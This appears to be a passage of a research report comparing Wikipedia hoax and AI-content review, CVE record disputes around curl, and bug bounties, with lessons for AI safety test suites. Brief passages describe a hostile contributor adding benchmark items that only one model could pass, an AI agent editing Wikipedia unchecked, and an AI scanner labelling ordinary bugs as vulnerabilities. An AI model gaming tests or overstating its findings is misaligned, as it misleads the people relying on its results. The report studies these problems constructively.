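The researchers compared four groups of articles to find out what helps a hoax survive. "Successful" hoaxes lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, while patrollers caught the "failed" ones.

| Group | Plain text, as opposed to formatting and links (mean) | Links to other articles (median) | Creator had registered within the past hour |
|---|---|---|---|
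| Genuine, never flagged | 58% | 12 | About 3% |
| Genuine, wrongly flagged | 81% | 3 | 25% |
| Successful hoaxes | 71% | 11 | 25% |
| Failed hoaxes | 92% | 0 | 60% |

Successful hoaxes looked more like normal articles than the genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes. Patrollers seem to have relied heavily on presentation, which made them more likely to miss carefully written hoaxes and to flag honest beginners' articles. Reviewers of test items could make the same mistake if they trust a submission because it has tidy files and complete documentation.

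Mentions in other articles were harder to fake, because real subjects usually have them long before they get their own article. Some hoaxers created such mentions themselves, apparently while hiding their identity. An editor who had not logged in added the first mention for 45% of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% of genuine articles. The researchers suspected that many of these editors were the hoaxers, but could not prove it.

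In a final experiment, people saw pairs of articles and had to pick the hoax without following links or searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for the researchers' program. The program had an advantage because it could also use the creator's editing history and mentions in other articles. The gap still suggests that test reviewers should see where an item came from as well as the item itself. But judging items by such records also penalizes honest newcomers, as the wrongly flagged articles show.

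### The cost to newcomers

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. Halfaker and colleagues argued in 2013 that quality control was partly to blame. The share of newcomers who meant well had stayed fairly steady, but experienced editors and their software were rejecting more of those newcomers' work. Newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay. The study was observational, so it could not rule out that some of them would have left anyway. In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated as many of the tests as they could on hundreds of other wikis and found a similar pattern.

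Several changes since then were meant to make review less hostile. In late 2015, Halfaker launched ORES, a service that scores edits for patrollers. It estimates separately whether an edit is damaging and whether its author meant well, so a patroller can help a clumsy beginner instead of treating them as a vandal. A randomised trial found that inviting newcomers to a help forum called the Teahouse slightly increased the number who stayed. Portuguese Wikipedia instead became more restrictive and stopped people from editing without an account.

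ORES was itself biased against unregistered editors. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) tested it on Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit much like Wikipedia, and reported a disparate impact ratio of 5.69, meaning that ORES flagged unregistered editors' edits nearly six times as often as those of registered editors. Part of the gap may be justified, because unregistered editors do commit more vandalism. A model that ignored who made the edit was the fairest of those tested, but the researchers chose a different one that was fairer than ORES and also more accurate.

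Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, tried to reduce the bias by training a model only on unregistered editors' changes, so it could not learn to treat the lack of an account as a warning sign. The model covers 47 languages, over 60% more than ORES. It predicts whether other editors will reverse a change, which is easy to learn from past records but differs from whether the change is wrong.

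Even experts can find that hard to judge. An experienced editor reviewed 1,000 Wikidata changes for *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, and 755 remained after the researchers excluded those marked "not sure". The sample was chosen to cover the whole range of suspicion scores, so the share of doubtful cases among ordinary edits may differ. An admission process for tests should let reviewers answer "not sure" and should pass those tests to someone else.

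### Three failures of review

In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that much of the Scots Wikipedia was not really in Scots, a language closely related to English. An American teenager who did not speak Scots had created more than 20,000 articles, about a third of the total, largely by replacing English words with spellings from an online dictionary. The teenager had started in 2013 at age 12 and had become an administrator. There was no sign of bad faith, and the edits were public, but too few Scots speakers were reading them. The same could happen to a test suite if one enthusiastic volunteer wrote or translated most of its items in a language the maintainers cannot read. Maintainers can at least measure each contributor's share of the items in each language, and look for an outside reader when one person dominates.

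Chinese Wikipedia is far larger, but it did not have enough people who could check medieval Russian history. An editor known as Zhemao spent about a decade writing more than 200 connected articles on it, mixing real people and places with invented wars and an invented silver mine. The articles were long and had many footnotes, often to obscure Russian works. Zhemao also claimed academic credentials and used other accounts to support the main one. A Chinese novelist, Yifan, exposed the hoax in 2022 after trying to learn more about the mine and finding that the sources did not support the story. Other editors had trusted Zhemao partly because of the long, apparently scholarly record. Graded rights have the same weakness, because someone who plans to deceive can earn them with patient work.

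At Croatian Wikipedia, the reviewers themselves caused the problems. An outside expert's assessment, published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021, concluded that a group of administrators had effectively controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020. They slanted articles towards far-right views of history, for instance by playing down the crimes of the Ustaše, Croatia's fascist movement during the Second World War. They also blocked critics and manipulated elections. Croatian newspapers reported the bias in 2013, and the education minister warned students not to rely on the site, but the group kept control for years afterwards.

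The Croatian edition had all the usual safeguards, but the people who operated them used them to protect false content. A detection model trained on that edition's reversals would have learned to flag honest corrections as likely vandalism. The assessment suggested that the Croatian edition could choose administrators jointly with the closely related Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which would make it harder for a small group to take over. The equivalent for a test suite would be an appeal to someone the maintainers did not appoint.

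### Machine-written text

Patrollers have often used fluent writing as a sign that a contributor knows the subject. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, argues in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that language models have made this signal unreliable. The models also make it easy to write propaganda or advertising in Wikipedia's neutral style.

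In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set two AI detectors so that each flagged 1% of articles too old to be AI-generated. The detectors then flagged about 5% of new English articles from August 2024. The researchers treated this as a lower bound because detectors miss some machine-written text, but part of the 5% will be false alarms. The figure is also more than two years old.

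Machine-written material can also enter Wikipedia through its citations. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the technology publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Next's full list has about 20,000 such sites. An editor who checks a sentence against one of them may find that the two match, even though both are unreliable.

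English Wikipedia has tightened its rules in steps:

- **August 2025.** Administrators gained the power to delete unreviewed machine-written articles without the usual seven-day discussion. The rule, called G15, applies to pages with clear signs of neglect. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists leftover chatbot phrases, invented references and real references on unrelated subjects.
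- **November 2025.** A short guideline told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch, as Willison (2025) recorded.
- **March 2026.** Editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite any article text. They may still use them to suggest small changes to their own writing and to translate articles from other editions.

More than 40 editors discussed the March rule, and most supported it, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, worried that such agents could work without stopping and do far more damage than any human editor could.

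Other editions have adopted rules at different speeds. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026, as InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes uneven rules across language editions.

A ban is hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a text. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. If only 5% of the articles they judged were machine-written, about two-thirds of their flags would be wrong, as in the earlier screening example. Editors should do better because they usually look at articles that already seem suspicious, but a mistaken accusation could easily drive away a newcomer.

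林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that English Wikipedia therefore does not accept a high detector score alone as a reason for fast deletion. Volunteers are also supposed to check the sources. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real German and French works, but they were off-topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A program that only checked whether the references existed would have passed the passage. Ross says that language models often get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source.

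Checking every sentence takes much longer than generating it. Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a series of contributions without reading each one if their author has a history of AI use. The author must have been blocked for it, become inactive or agreed to the clean-up, unless editors have agreed in a public discussion that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely machine-written. If the author is the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting it, and an uninvolved administrator checks the case after five days. Anyone can restore the material, but they must first review it and its sources and take responsibility for it.

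Under this rule, the person who wants to keep the text has to do the work, which is sensible when one contributor can produce more than all the reviewers can read. It will also remove some good material. The same rule would work for a test suite only if the maintainers had recorded who submitted each item and when. It would also need a limit to stop rivals from using one proven offence to remove a contributor's sound but inconvenient tests. Wikipedia's requirement for an uninvolved administrator partly prevents such misuse, though the Croatian case shows that this safeguard depends on having an administrator who is uninvolved.

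### What carries over to test suites

Reverting edits works on Wikipedia because the harm from a false sentence largely stops when someone corrects it. Readers may remember the error, and a book may repeat it, but the next visitor sees the correct version. A bad safety test can affect a published score, and removing the test does not change the score in a company's safety report or the model release decision that relied on that score.

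Keeping the results for each item makes some of this damage reversible. In the earlier example, model B passed 901 of 1,021 items after a hostile contributor had added 21 that only B could pass. Someone with B's item-by-item results can remove those 21 and get 880 out of 1,000 without running the model again. Someone with only the total would have to repeat the whole evaluation, and the model might no longer be available. Even complete records cannot reverse the effect of an item on a model that has already trained on it, or undo the theft of a password by a task's code.

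A suite should therefore hold new items back, as German Wikipedia does with edits from newcomers. Maintainers could publish a submitted item for inspection but leave it out of the official score until reviewers accept it. Code needs stricter treatment, since running it even once may do harm. The delay would matter less for a test suite than for an encyclopedia, which has to keep up with the news.

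Wikipedia's sourcing rules carry over only partly to AI safety tests. If a test question has a factual answer, its author can cite a source and a reviewer can check that the source supports the answer. But no source can establish whether a partly helpful reply to a question about drugs is safe. For such items, the nearest equivalent is a written judging rule with examples of responses that should pass and fail, so that a second reviewer can reach a verdict independently.

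Most suites will also have far fewer volunteers than English Wikipedia. In that respect they resemble the Scots edition, or Chinese Wikipedia's coverage of medieval Russia, where anyone could see every edit but too few qualified people read them. Paying one competent outsider per language or specialist field to check a sample would probably help these suites more than copying Wikipedia's whole system of patrols and permissions.

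## Operating record: software vulnerability databases

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of software security flaws, needs far fewer volunteers than Wikipedia because it lets nearly 500 organisations write records about the products they know best. It gives each flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2020-19909, so that people in different organisations can tell whether they mean the same flaw. As with a test suite, many people who rely on an entry never check it.

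### From a flaw to a record

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can read the passwords saved in a browser and reports this to the browser's maker. The maker is probably a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue identifiers for a stated range of products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA closest to the product the first chance to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability, assign an identifier and publish a record. The record must name at least one product, describe the flaw and state its type, and link to a public source other than itself.

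If the maker is not a CNA or cannot be reached, the researcher can go to MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme. MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort and accepts a request if it judges the claim unique and valid. It also decides most appeals. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, funds the programme.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a separate database run by NIST, has traditionally added two things that companies need. One is a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. The other is a machine-readable list of affected products, which a company can compare with what it has installed.

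Anyone who spots a mistake in a CVE record has to persuade the CNA that owns it to fix it. The GitHub Advisory Database, which covers open-source packages, lets anyone propose an edit, and GitHub's staff review it before it takes effect. OSV, a database that Google started, collects records from many other databases, so a correction normally has to start at the source. For instance, OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), about a password leak, comes from a file on the affected project's website. GitHub's method would suit a test suite best, because users could see both the proposed correction and the decision.

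### Rules that a test suite could borrow

CVE numbers identify faults, so the closest equivalent for a test suite would be a numbered register of faults found in test items. The items also need permanent identifiers, separate from the fault numbers, because one fault can affect many items.

Under the CVE rules, problems count as separate faults mainly if each can be fixed independently. If 40 refusal tests share a grader that does not recognise "I think it's illegal" as a refusal, that is one fault, and its entry should list all 40 tests. If five of the prompts are also ambiguous, each of those needs its own entry, because fixing the grader would not fix the prompts. Products that contain the same faulty code share one CVE identifier. If benchmarks followed the same rule, the wrong answer copied from MMLU-Pro into JudgeBench would have a single entry, which users of either benchmark could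 find.

A CNA can later split one record into several or merge duplicates. After a merger, it has to mark the redundant records "rejected" and explain why, so someone who looks up an old number learns what happened to it. If people disagree about whether a flaw is real, the CNA can keep the record and tag it "disputed". It must explain the disagreement, and programme members that display the record must show the explanation. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

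The disputed tag would let maintainers record a contested safety verdict without treating it as an error. They would still have to decide whether to count the item in the score, whereas a reader of a CVE record can weigh both sides. Maintainers could publish the score with and without disputed items, which would also show whether the disagreement affects the result.

CNAs seldom withdraw a record after publishing it. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley counted rejected and disputed records. He is a member of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme. The table groups the records by the year in their identifiers.

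| Year | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Still published but disputed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 517 | 86 | 126 |
| 2024 | 547 | 190 | 105 |
| 2025 | 1,545 | 103 | 120 |

Even in 2024, CNAs withdrew only about 0.5% of the records they had published. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that few people try. The counts are consistent with either explanation. FrontierMath had also received few corrections before an audit led Epoch AI to change 42% of its problems.

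### A record that curl could not remove

The history of CVE-2020-19909 supports Beardsley's second explanation. The vulnerability concerns curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. One setting is the number of seconds curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a very large value produced a result too big for the computer to store correctly. On Windows, a user who asked for a delay of more than about 25 days could get a much shorter one.

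A user reported this bug in July 2019. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) that the project classed it as an ordinary bug and released a fix that September. The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2020-19909* (2023), shows that someone reserved an identifier in August 2020. MITRE published the record on 22 August 2023 for a person whose name the curl developers never learned.

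Nobody had notified the curl project, which learned of the record on 25 August when a user asked about it on the project's mailing list. By then the NVD had given the flaw a score of 9.8, which implied that anyone on the internet could take over a machine running curl. Other websites copied the score.

Stenberg (2023) wanted the record rejected, but at first could not tell which CNA had issued the number or find a public way to request a rejection. MITRE refused his eventual request. In its reply, which appears in curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), MITRE argued that unexpectedly frequent retries could overload a server. It did tag the record as disputed and add a note that harm is "not especially plausible" because the fault arises only when a user has asked curl to wait for weeks or longer.

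The NVD was easier to persuade, and on 5 September it lowered the score to 3.3. It cited Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knew, no curl developer had taken part. It would not remove the record while MITRE considered it valid. Stenberg reports in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that the NVD told him it assumes the worst case when information is missing or unclear. As a result, a vague report can get a higher score than a detailed one.

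Withdrawal was hard mainly because curl did not own the record. The person who filed it did not have to demonstrate any harm, but curl had to convince MITRE that there was none. The current rules still favor issuing identifiers over rejecting reports. Under them, CNAs should agree when a product's maker says that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule applies when the maker says that none exists. CNAs that cannot decide should issue an identifier. These rules make sense if the greater danger is a company hiding its flaws, but they also protect bad reports about honest projects.

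The record is still public. In October 2026 Siemens added several industrial controllers to its list of affected products, more than seven years after curl fixed the bug.

Curl became a CNA in January 2024, largely to stop such filings. That same month MITRE published another anonymous record about curl, CVE-2023-52071, which it had numbered a few weeks earlier. MITRE again preferred to tag the record as disputed rather than reject it, partly because the person who filed it might object to a rejection, according to Stenberg (2024). Curl could now appeal through Red Hat, the software company above it in the CNA hierarchy, and MITRE had rejected the record by 23 February. The claim was about as weak as the first, so the rejection was probably due to curl's new standing or the public criticism. Corrections to a test suite should not depend on either. Anyone should be able to challenge an item,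 and the person who submitted it should have to show that it works.

### How accurate the records are

Several studies have compared large numbers of records to estimate how common errors are, which individual disputes cannot show. Ying Dong and colleagues (2019) used software to extract affected versions from the descriptions of about 78,000 CVE entries and compared them with the NVD's product lists. Only about 60% matched exactly. Some lists included unaffected versions, and others omitted affected ones. Extraction errors may explain part of the mismatch, but a company would often have reached different conclusions depending on which source it used.

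Severity scores depend heavily on who assigns them, and also on when. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use the standard scoring system. When 59 of them later scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68% changed their severity rating for at least some of the vulnerabilities. A second score from an official body does not necessarily help. In December 2024 the curl project rated one of its own flaws "low", and CISA then scored it 9.1, or "critical", as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*.

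Turning security records into test data can add errors. Roland Croft, Ali Babar and Mehdi Kholoosi (2023) examined four collections of code used to train and test software for finding vulnerabilities. In the collections taken from real projects, 20–71% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked were wrong. Across all four, 17–99% of the entries were duplicates. One cause of wrong labels was the assumption that all code changed in a security fix had been vulnerable, although programmers often tidy up unrelated code at the same time.

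Duplicates can contaminate a test by putting the same example in both the training data and the test. The study does not measure errors in CVE itself, since some of the collections did not come from CVE records. It does show that permanent identifiers are not enough to prevent duplication, and that someone also has to compare the content behind them.

### More records than anyone can check

The number of CVE records has grown every year since 2022, and in 2026 it more than doubled. The table adds up the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

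| Year | Records published |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 |
| 2023 | 28,312 |
| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| 2026, January to November | 106,057 |

CNAs published 17,223 records in November 2026, nearly six times as many as in November 2025. At mid-year, the security association FIRST was forecasting roughly 66,000 records for 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The count passed that figure in September.

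AI tools that find flaws are probably the main reason for the recent surge, but reporting rules matter too. After the Linux project became a CNA in February 2024, it began to issue identifiers for thousands of bug fixes. One contributor's policy can therefore change the total even when software security hasn't changed. Similarly, a test suite can grow by thousands of items because one contributor splits tests more finely than everyone else.

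The NVD fell behind in early 2024, before the surge, because NIST lacked the money to process records on time. In 2025 it added details to nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear the backlog. At November's rate of publication, that amount of work would cover about one new record in five.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record (NIST, 2026). It still lists them all, but promptly adds details only to those that meet its priorities, which include flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical software. It moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA has supplied one. Users can request an analysis by email.

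Under this policy, users can at least see which records nobody at NIST has examined. A test suite should likewise label items its reviewers have not yet reviewed and exclude them from the official score.

More submissions also mean more work for the people who receive them. In July 2026 more than 700 people registered for the programme's forum on flaws found with AI. Participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and reports of flaws that did not exist (CVE Program, 2026). Stig Palmquist, who works with volunteer maintainers, said that long AI-written reports made the genuine findings harder to assess. Participants wanted short reports with proof that the flaw can be exploited and, if possible, a proposed fix. Programmes that pay for reports face similar problems.

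Others at the forum were less worried. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher, argued that CVE exists to name flaws, and that a longer list mostly reflects better detection and more organisations taking part. Only a small share of the records need urgent action. That argument is reasonable for a catalogue, whose users can ignore irrelevant entries, but weaker for a test suite, where every accepted item affects the average.

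The programme has also depended on a single funder. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to put CISA's responsibility into law. Officials have since warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). CISA published a plan to improve data quality in September 2026, but outside experts objected that CISA had not released the baseline measurements (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026). Others need those measurements to tell whether quality improves.

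### When a company judges its own flaws

No central team could have written 106,000 records in 11 months, so the programme has little choice but to delegate. The makers of a product also usually understand its flaws best, but they have a reason to play them down. Tom Pace, head of the security company NetRise, claims in CyberScoop's *Despite challenges, the CVE program is a public-private partnership* that many companies become CNAs to hide vulnerabilities.

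Alec Summers of MITRE replied that the system has safeguards against this. A researcher can dispute a CNA's refusal and take the case to a higher body, which can impose sanctions for breaking the rules. The CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which this worked. A company had denied that a reported flaw was a vulnerability. Another CNA took up the researcher's complaint and eventually published the record itself.

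Appeals can be slow. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checks a website's identity but decided not to issue an identifier. An attack would have required an unusual web address that ordinary internet lookups cannot find, along with other unlikely conditions. Stenberg argues in *a CVE dispute* that each new record creates work for security teams around the world, so a tiny risk may not justify one. The person who reported the bug appealed in February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times, got essentially the same answer each time, and ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, more than four months after the appeal.

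Curl's reasoning is persuasive, and the whole discussion is public. But a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing flaw could use the same argument, and MITRE mostly repeated curl's explanation in its ruling. Board members acknowledged in January 2026 that the programme handles disputes through long email threads, which makes cases hard to track. If records published in the first 11 months of 2026 are disputed at the same rate as those numbered in 2025, there will be about 360 disputes.

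Members also disagree about what a dispute should achieve. Some want a group with varied perspectives to make a final decision, while others would rather keep both views on the record and let users decide (CVE Board, 2025).

A more basic limit is that appeals require an outsider who knows about the flaw. If a company finds a vulnerability itself and keeps quiet, nobody else can appeal. NIST's decision to stop routinely adding its own severity scores removes another outside check. That may be a smaller loss than it seems, given how badly the NVD misjudged the curl bug, but it leaves more users with only the CNA's opinion.

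A test suite can delegate review with less conflict of interest. For example, a group of Hausa speakers could manage the Hausa items while someone outside the group checks a random sample. Model developers should be able to challenge items their models fail, since those failures often expose faulty tests. Developers should have to give their reasons in public, and someone with no stake in the score should decide each challenge by a fixed deadline.

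## Operating record: bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company or project offers money to any outsider who reports a security flaw in its software. The CVE programme, by contrast, numbers flaws but doesn't pay people to find them. Bounties usually have no end date, unlike prize contests for attacks on AI models. A safety test suite that paid for contributions would work much like a bug bounty, and would need a way to attract good submissions without being overwhelmed by bad ones.

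### The bargain

The sponsor publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for, and a table of rewards. A reporter describes a flaw privately and explains how to reproduce it. If the sponsor's staff can reproduce the flaw and agree that it is a security problem, the sponsor pays the reporter, with higher rewards for more severe flaws. Only the first person to report a flaw is paid, and later reports of it are treated as duplicates. When curl, the file-transfer program from the CVE disputes, ran a bounty, the reward was roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg.

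Many sponsors use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. These platforms manage payments and act as a point of contact when a reporter and a sponsor disagree (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). The sponsor normally decides whether a flaw is real and how severe it is, though the reporter can object. Curl's security team sometimes set a severity against the reporter's wishes.

If a sponsor on HackerOne closes a report as "not applicable", the reporter's reputation score falls. Closing it as "informative" carries no penalty, so some of curl's reporters argued for that label. HackerOne also lets sponsors accept reports only from people with a good enough record, or limit how many reports one person can send in a given period.

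Curl's bounty began in April 2019 and received 477 reports in its first five and a half years. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. That was manageable because the team could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes.

### Why reporters don't check their own work

Suppose a reporter has a finding that is 20% likely to be real, and the reward is $500. Sending it unchecked earns $100 on average. Checking it first earns the same, because the reporter will still send it if it is real. But checking takes time, so a reporter who cares only about money won't do it.

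Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) prove this for a more general case in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. In their model, a reporter divides time between finding possible flaws and checking them. The reporter's gain is bΦD(t) − W(t + v), where b is the reward, Φ the share of findings that are real, D(t) the number of findings from t hours of searching, v the hours spent checking and W the value of an hour. Checking only reduces the gain, so the best choice is v = 0, however large the reward.

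The sponsor bears the cost of this choice. In the main example, a valid report is worth 10 units, processing any report costs 1 unit, and one finding in five is real. Ten unchecked reports are worth 20 units in total, but cost 10 to process and about 4 in rewards. If reporters had discarded the eight false findings themselves, processing would have cost only 2.

The researchers compared three remedies by how much each could improve the sponsor's net benefit.

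| Remedy | Gain if all reporters are good at checking | Gain if some are poor at it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports only from people with a high enough share of valid ones | 70% | 31% |
| Limit the number of reports per person | 55% | 13% |
| Deduct money for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

Deductions work best with a mixed group of reporters because each can check as much as is worthwhile. In the $500 example, a reporter who can check the finding for $40 worth of time will do so if an invalid report costs more than $50. A single accuracy standard requires careful and careless reporters to meet the same target. The limit on reports was the riskiest remedy because a badly chosen limit could leave the sponsor worse off than no limit. All three remedies could drive people away if the reward was too low.

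The percentages come from invented inputs, though the researchers say other reasonable inputs gave similar patterns. The model also doesn't account for false identities, which is a more serious problem for an open suite. A deduction means little to someone who has earned nothing and can open a new account. Stenberg makes the same complaint about reputation penalties and bans in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

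Platform data suggest that such rules can still help. HackerOne reported that sponsors had marked 54% of submissions as invalid before it began tackling the problem in 2015, and about 25% after it introduced record requirements and limits. On Bugcrowd's public programmes, the invalid share was 34.5% from January 2013 to June 2015. These figures, which Laszka and colleagues collected, leave out how many of the other reports were duplicates, so they don't show what share earned a reward or how many valid reports HackerOne's rules kept out.

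### Curl before and after payment

Language models made it much easier to write a convincing report. A reporter could paste some of curl's code into a chatbot and submit whatever flaw it described. These reports were often wrong, even though they were long and polished.

| Period | Reward | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | 15% |
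| First half of 2025 | Yes | About two a week | 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

By July 2025, about a fifth of that year's reports to curl's bug bounty were obvious "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text, and the curl team suspected that others were too. Three or four of the team's seven members spent at least half an hour each on every report. At a 5% success rate, the team spent at least 28 person-hours assessing 19 other reports for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

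The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026, by which time it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but according to HackerOne's data, other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year.

Reports to curl fell at first, then surged. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) found that almost every report now involved AI, but the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to its old level. Ordinary bugs also made up a larger share of the remaining reports. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

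Ending payment probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement, since the AI tools were getting better at the same time. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Curl's experience shows that a well-known project can get many good reports without paying for them. A new test suite in an obscure language may not attract as many.

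Good reports also took more work than bad ones, because someone had to verify each flaw, fix it, find out when it first appeared and write a public warning. Curl accepted no reports throughout July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. From 26 October it asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so outsiders could help assess and fix them, and kept only the more serious ones private (Stenberg).

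Maintainers of a test suite could divide submissions the same way. Most proposed items can go through public review, while hidden tests and prompts that reveal dangerous information need a private channel. Maintainers should also plan for the work of handling good submissions, which remains even if a filter removes every bad one.

### Machine-found flaws that were real

Some AI-assisted reporters were finding real flaws even when slop was at its worst. In December 2025, all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce had been found with AI tools, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter. By May 2026, scans with several such tools had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes.

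In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws. Under a demanding set of conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The report included a complete setup to reproduce the attack, and curl's team confirmed it within hours.

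In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the team made of them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were the vulnerabilities it claimed. Each report included code to reproduce the finding. Such code can prove that a program behaves unexpectedly, but a person still has to judge whether that behavior would harm anyone. Some of the other 36 problems might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, because Curl had since raised its standard.

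In safety testing, too, a contributor can prove that a model gave a particular response, but reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether it is dangerous. Paying only for "vulnerabilities" gives contributors a reason to exaggerate. Smaller payments for useful but minor findings would reduce that temptation.

### Google's pause and a quota on papers

In March 2026, Google began to require stronger proof for some reports to its bounty programme for open-source software, because many AI-generated reports described impossible triggers or flaws with little effect on security (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). This wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google closed the part of the programme that accepted reports of product vulnerabilities. The programme covers projects such as the Go programming language.

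Google froze its open-source bug bounty, citing a "significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). It still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software) and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027 (TechSpot, *Google pauses bug bounties for open source*, 2026).

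In the same year, Google offered money for reports and received mostly invalid ones, while curl offered none and received many good ones. This fits the theory that rewards encourage people to submit without checking, but a comparison of two programmes with different products and reporters isn't enough to establish it.

Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. These take less time to read, but someone still has to run the code. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused new submissions because of the volume of AI-generated reports.

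The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, instead limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it described the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that they rose again in October, to 42,152.

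That is an increase of 4.4%, but October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell. A personal limit stops a few people from sending dozens of papers each, but not thousands of people from sending one each. A quota for a test suite would similarly protect against a single enthusiastic contributor or careless mass submissions from one account, but not against a sudden rise in popularity or someone with many accounts.

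Maintainers may do better to base the quota on how many items they can review. If reviewers can properly check 50 items a week, maintainers could accept 50 into the queue and reserve some places for newcomers and for topics the suite lacks. That would at least make the delay visible, instead of letting reviewers rush as the backlog grows.

### Bounties for AI failures

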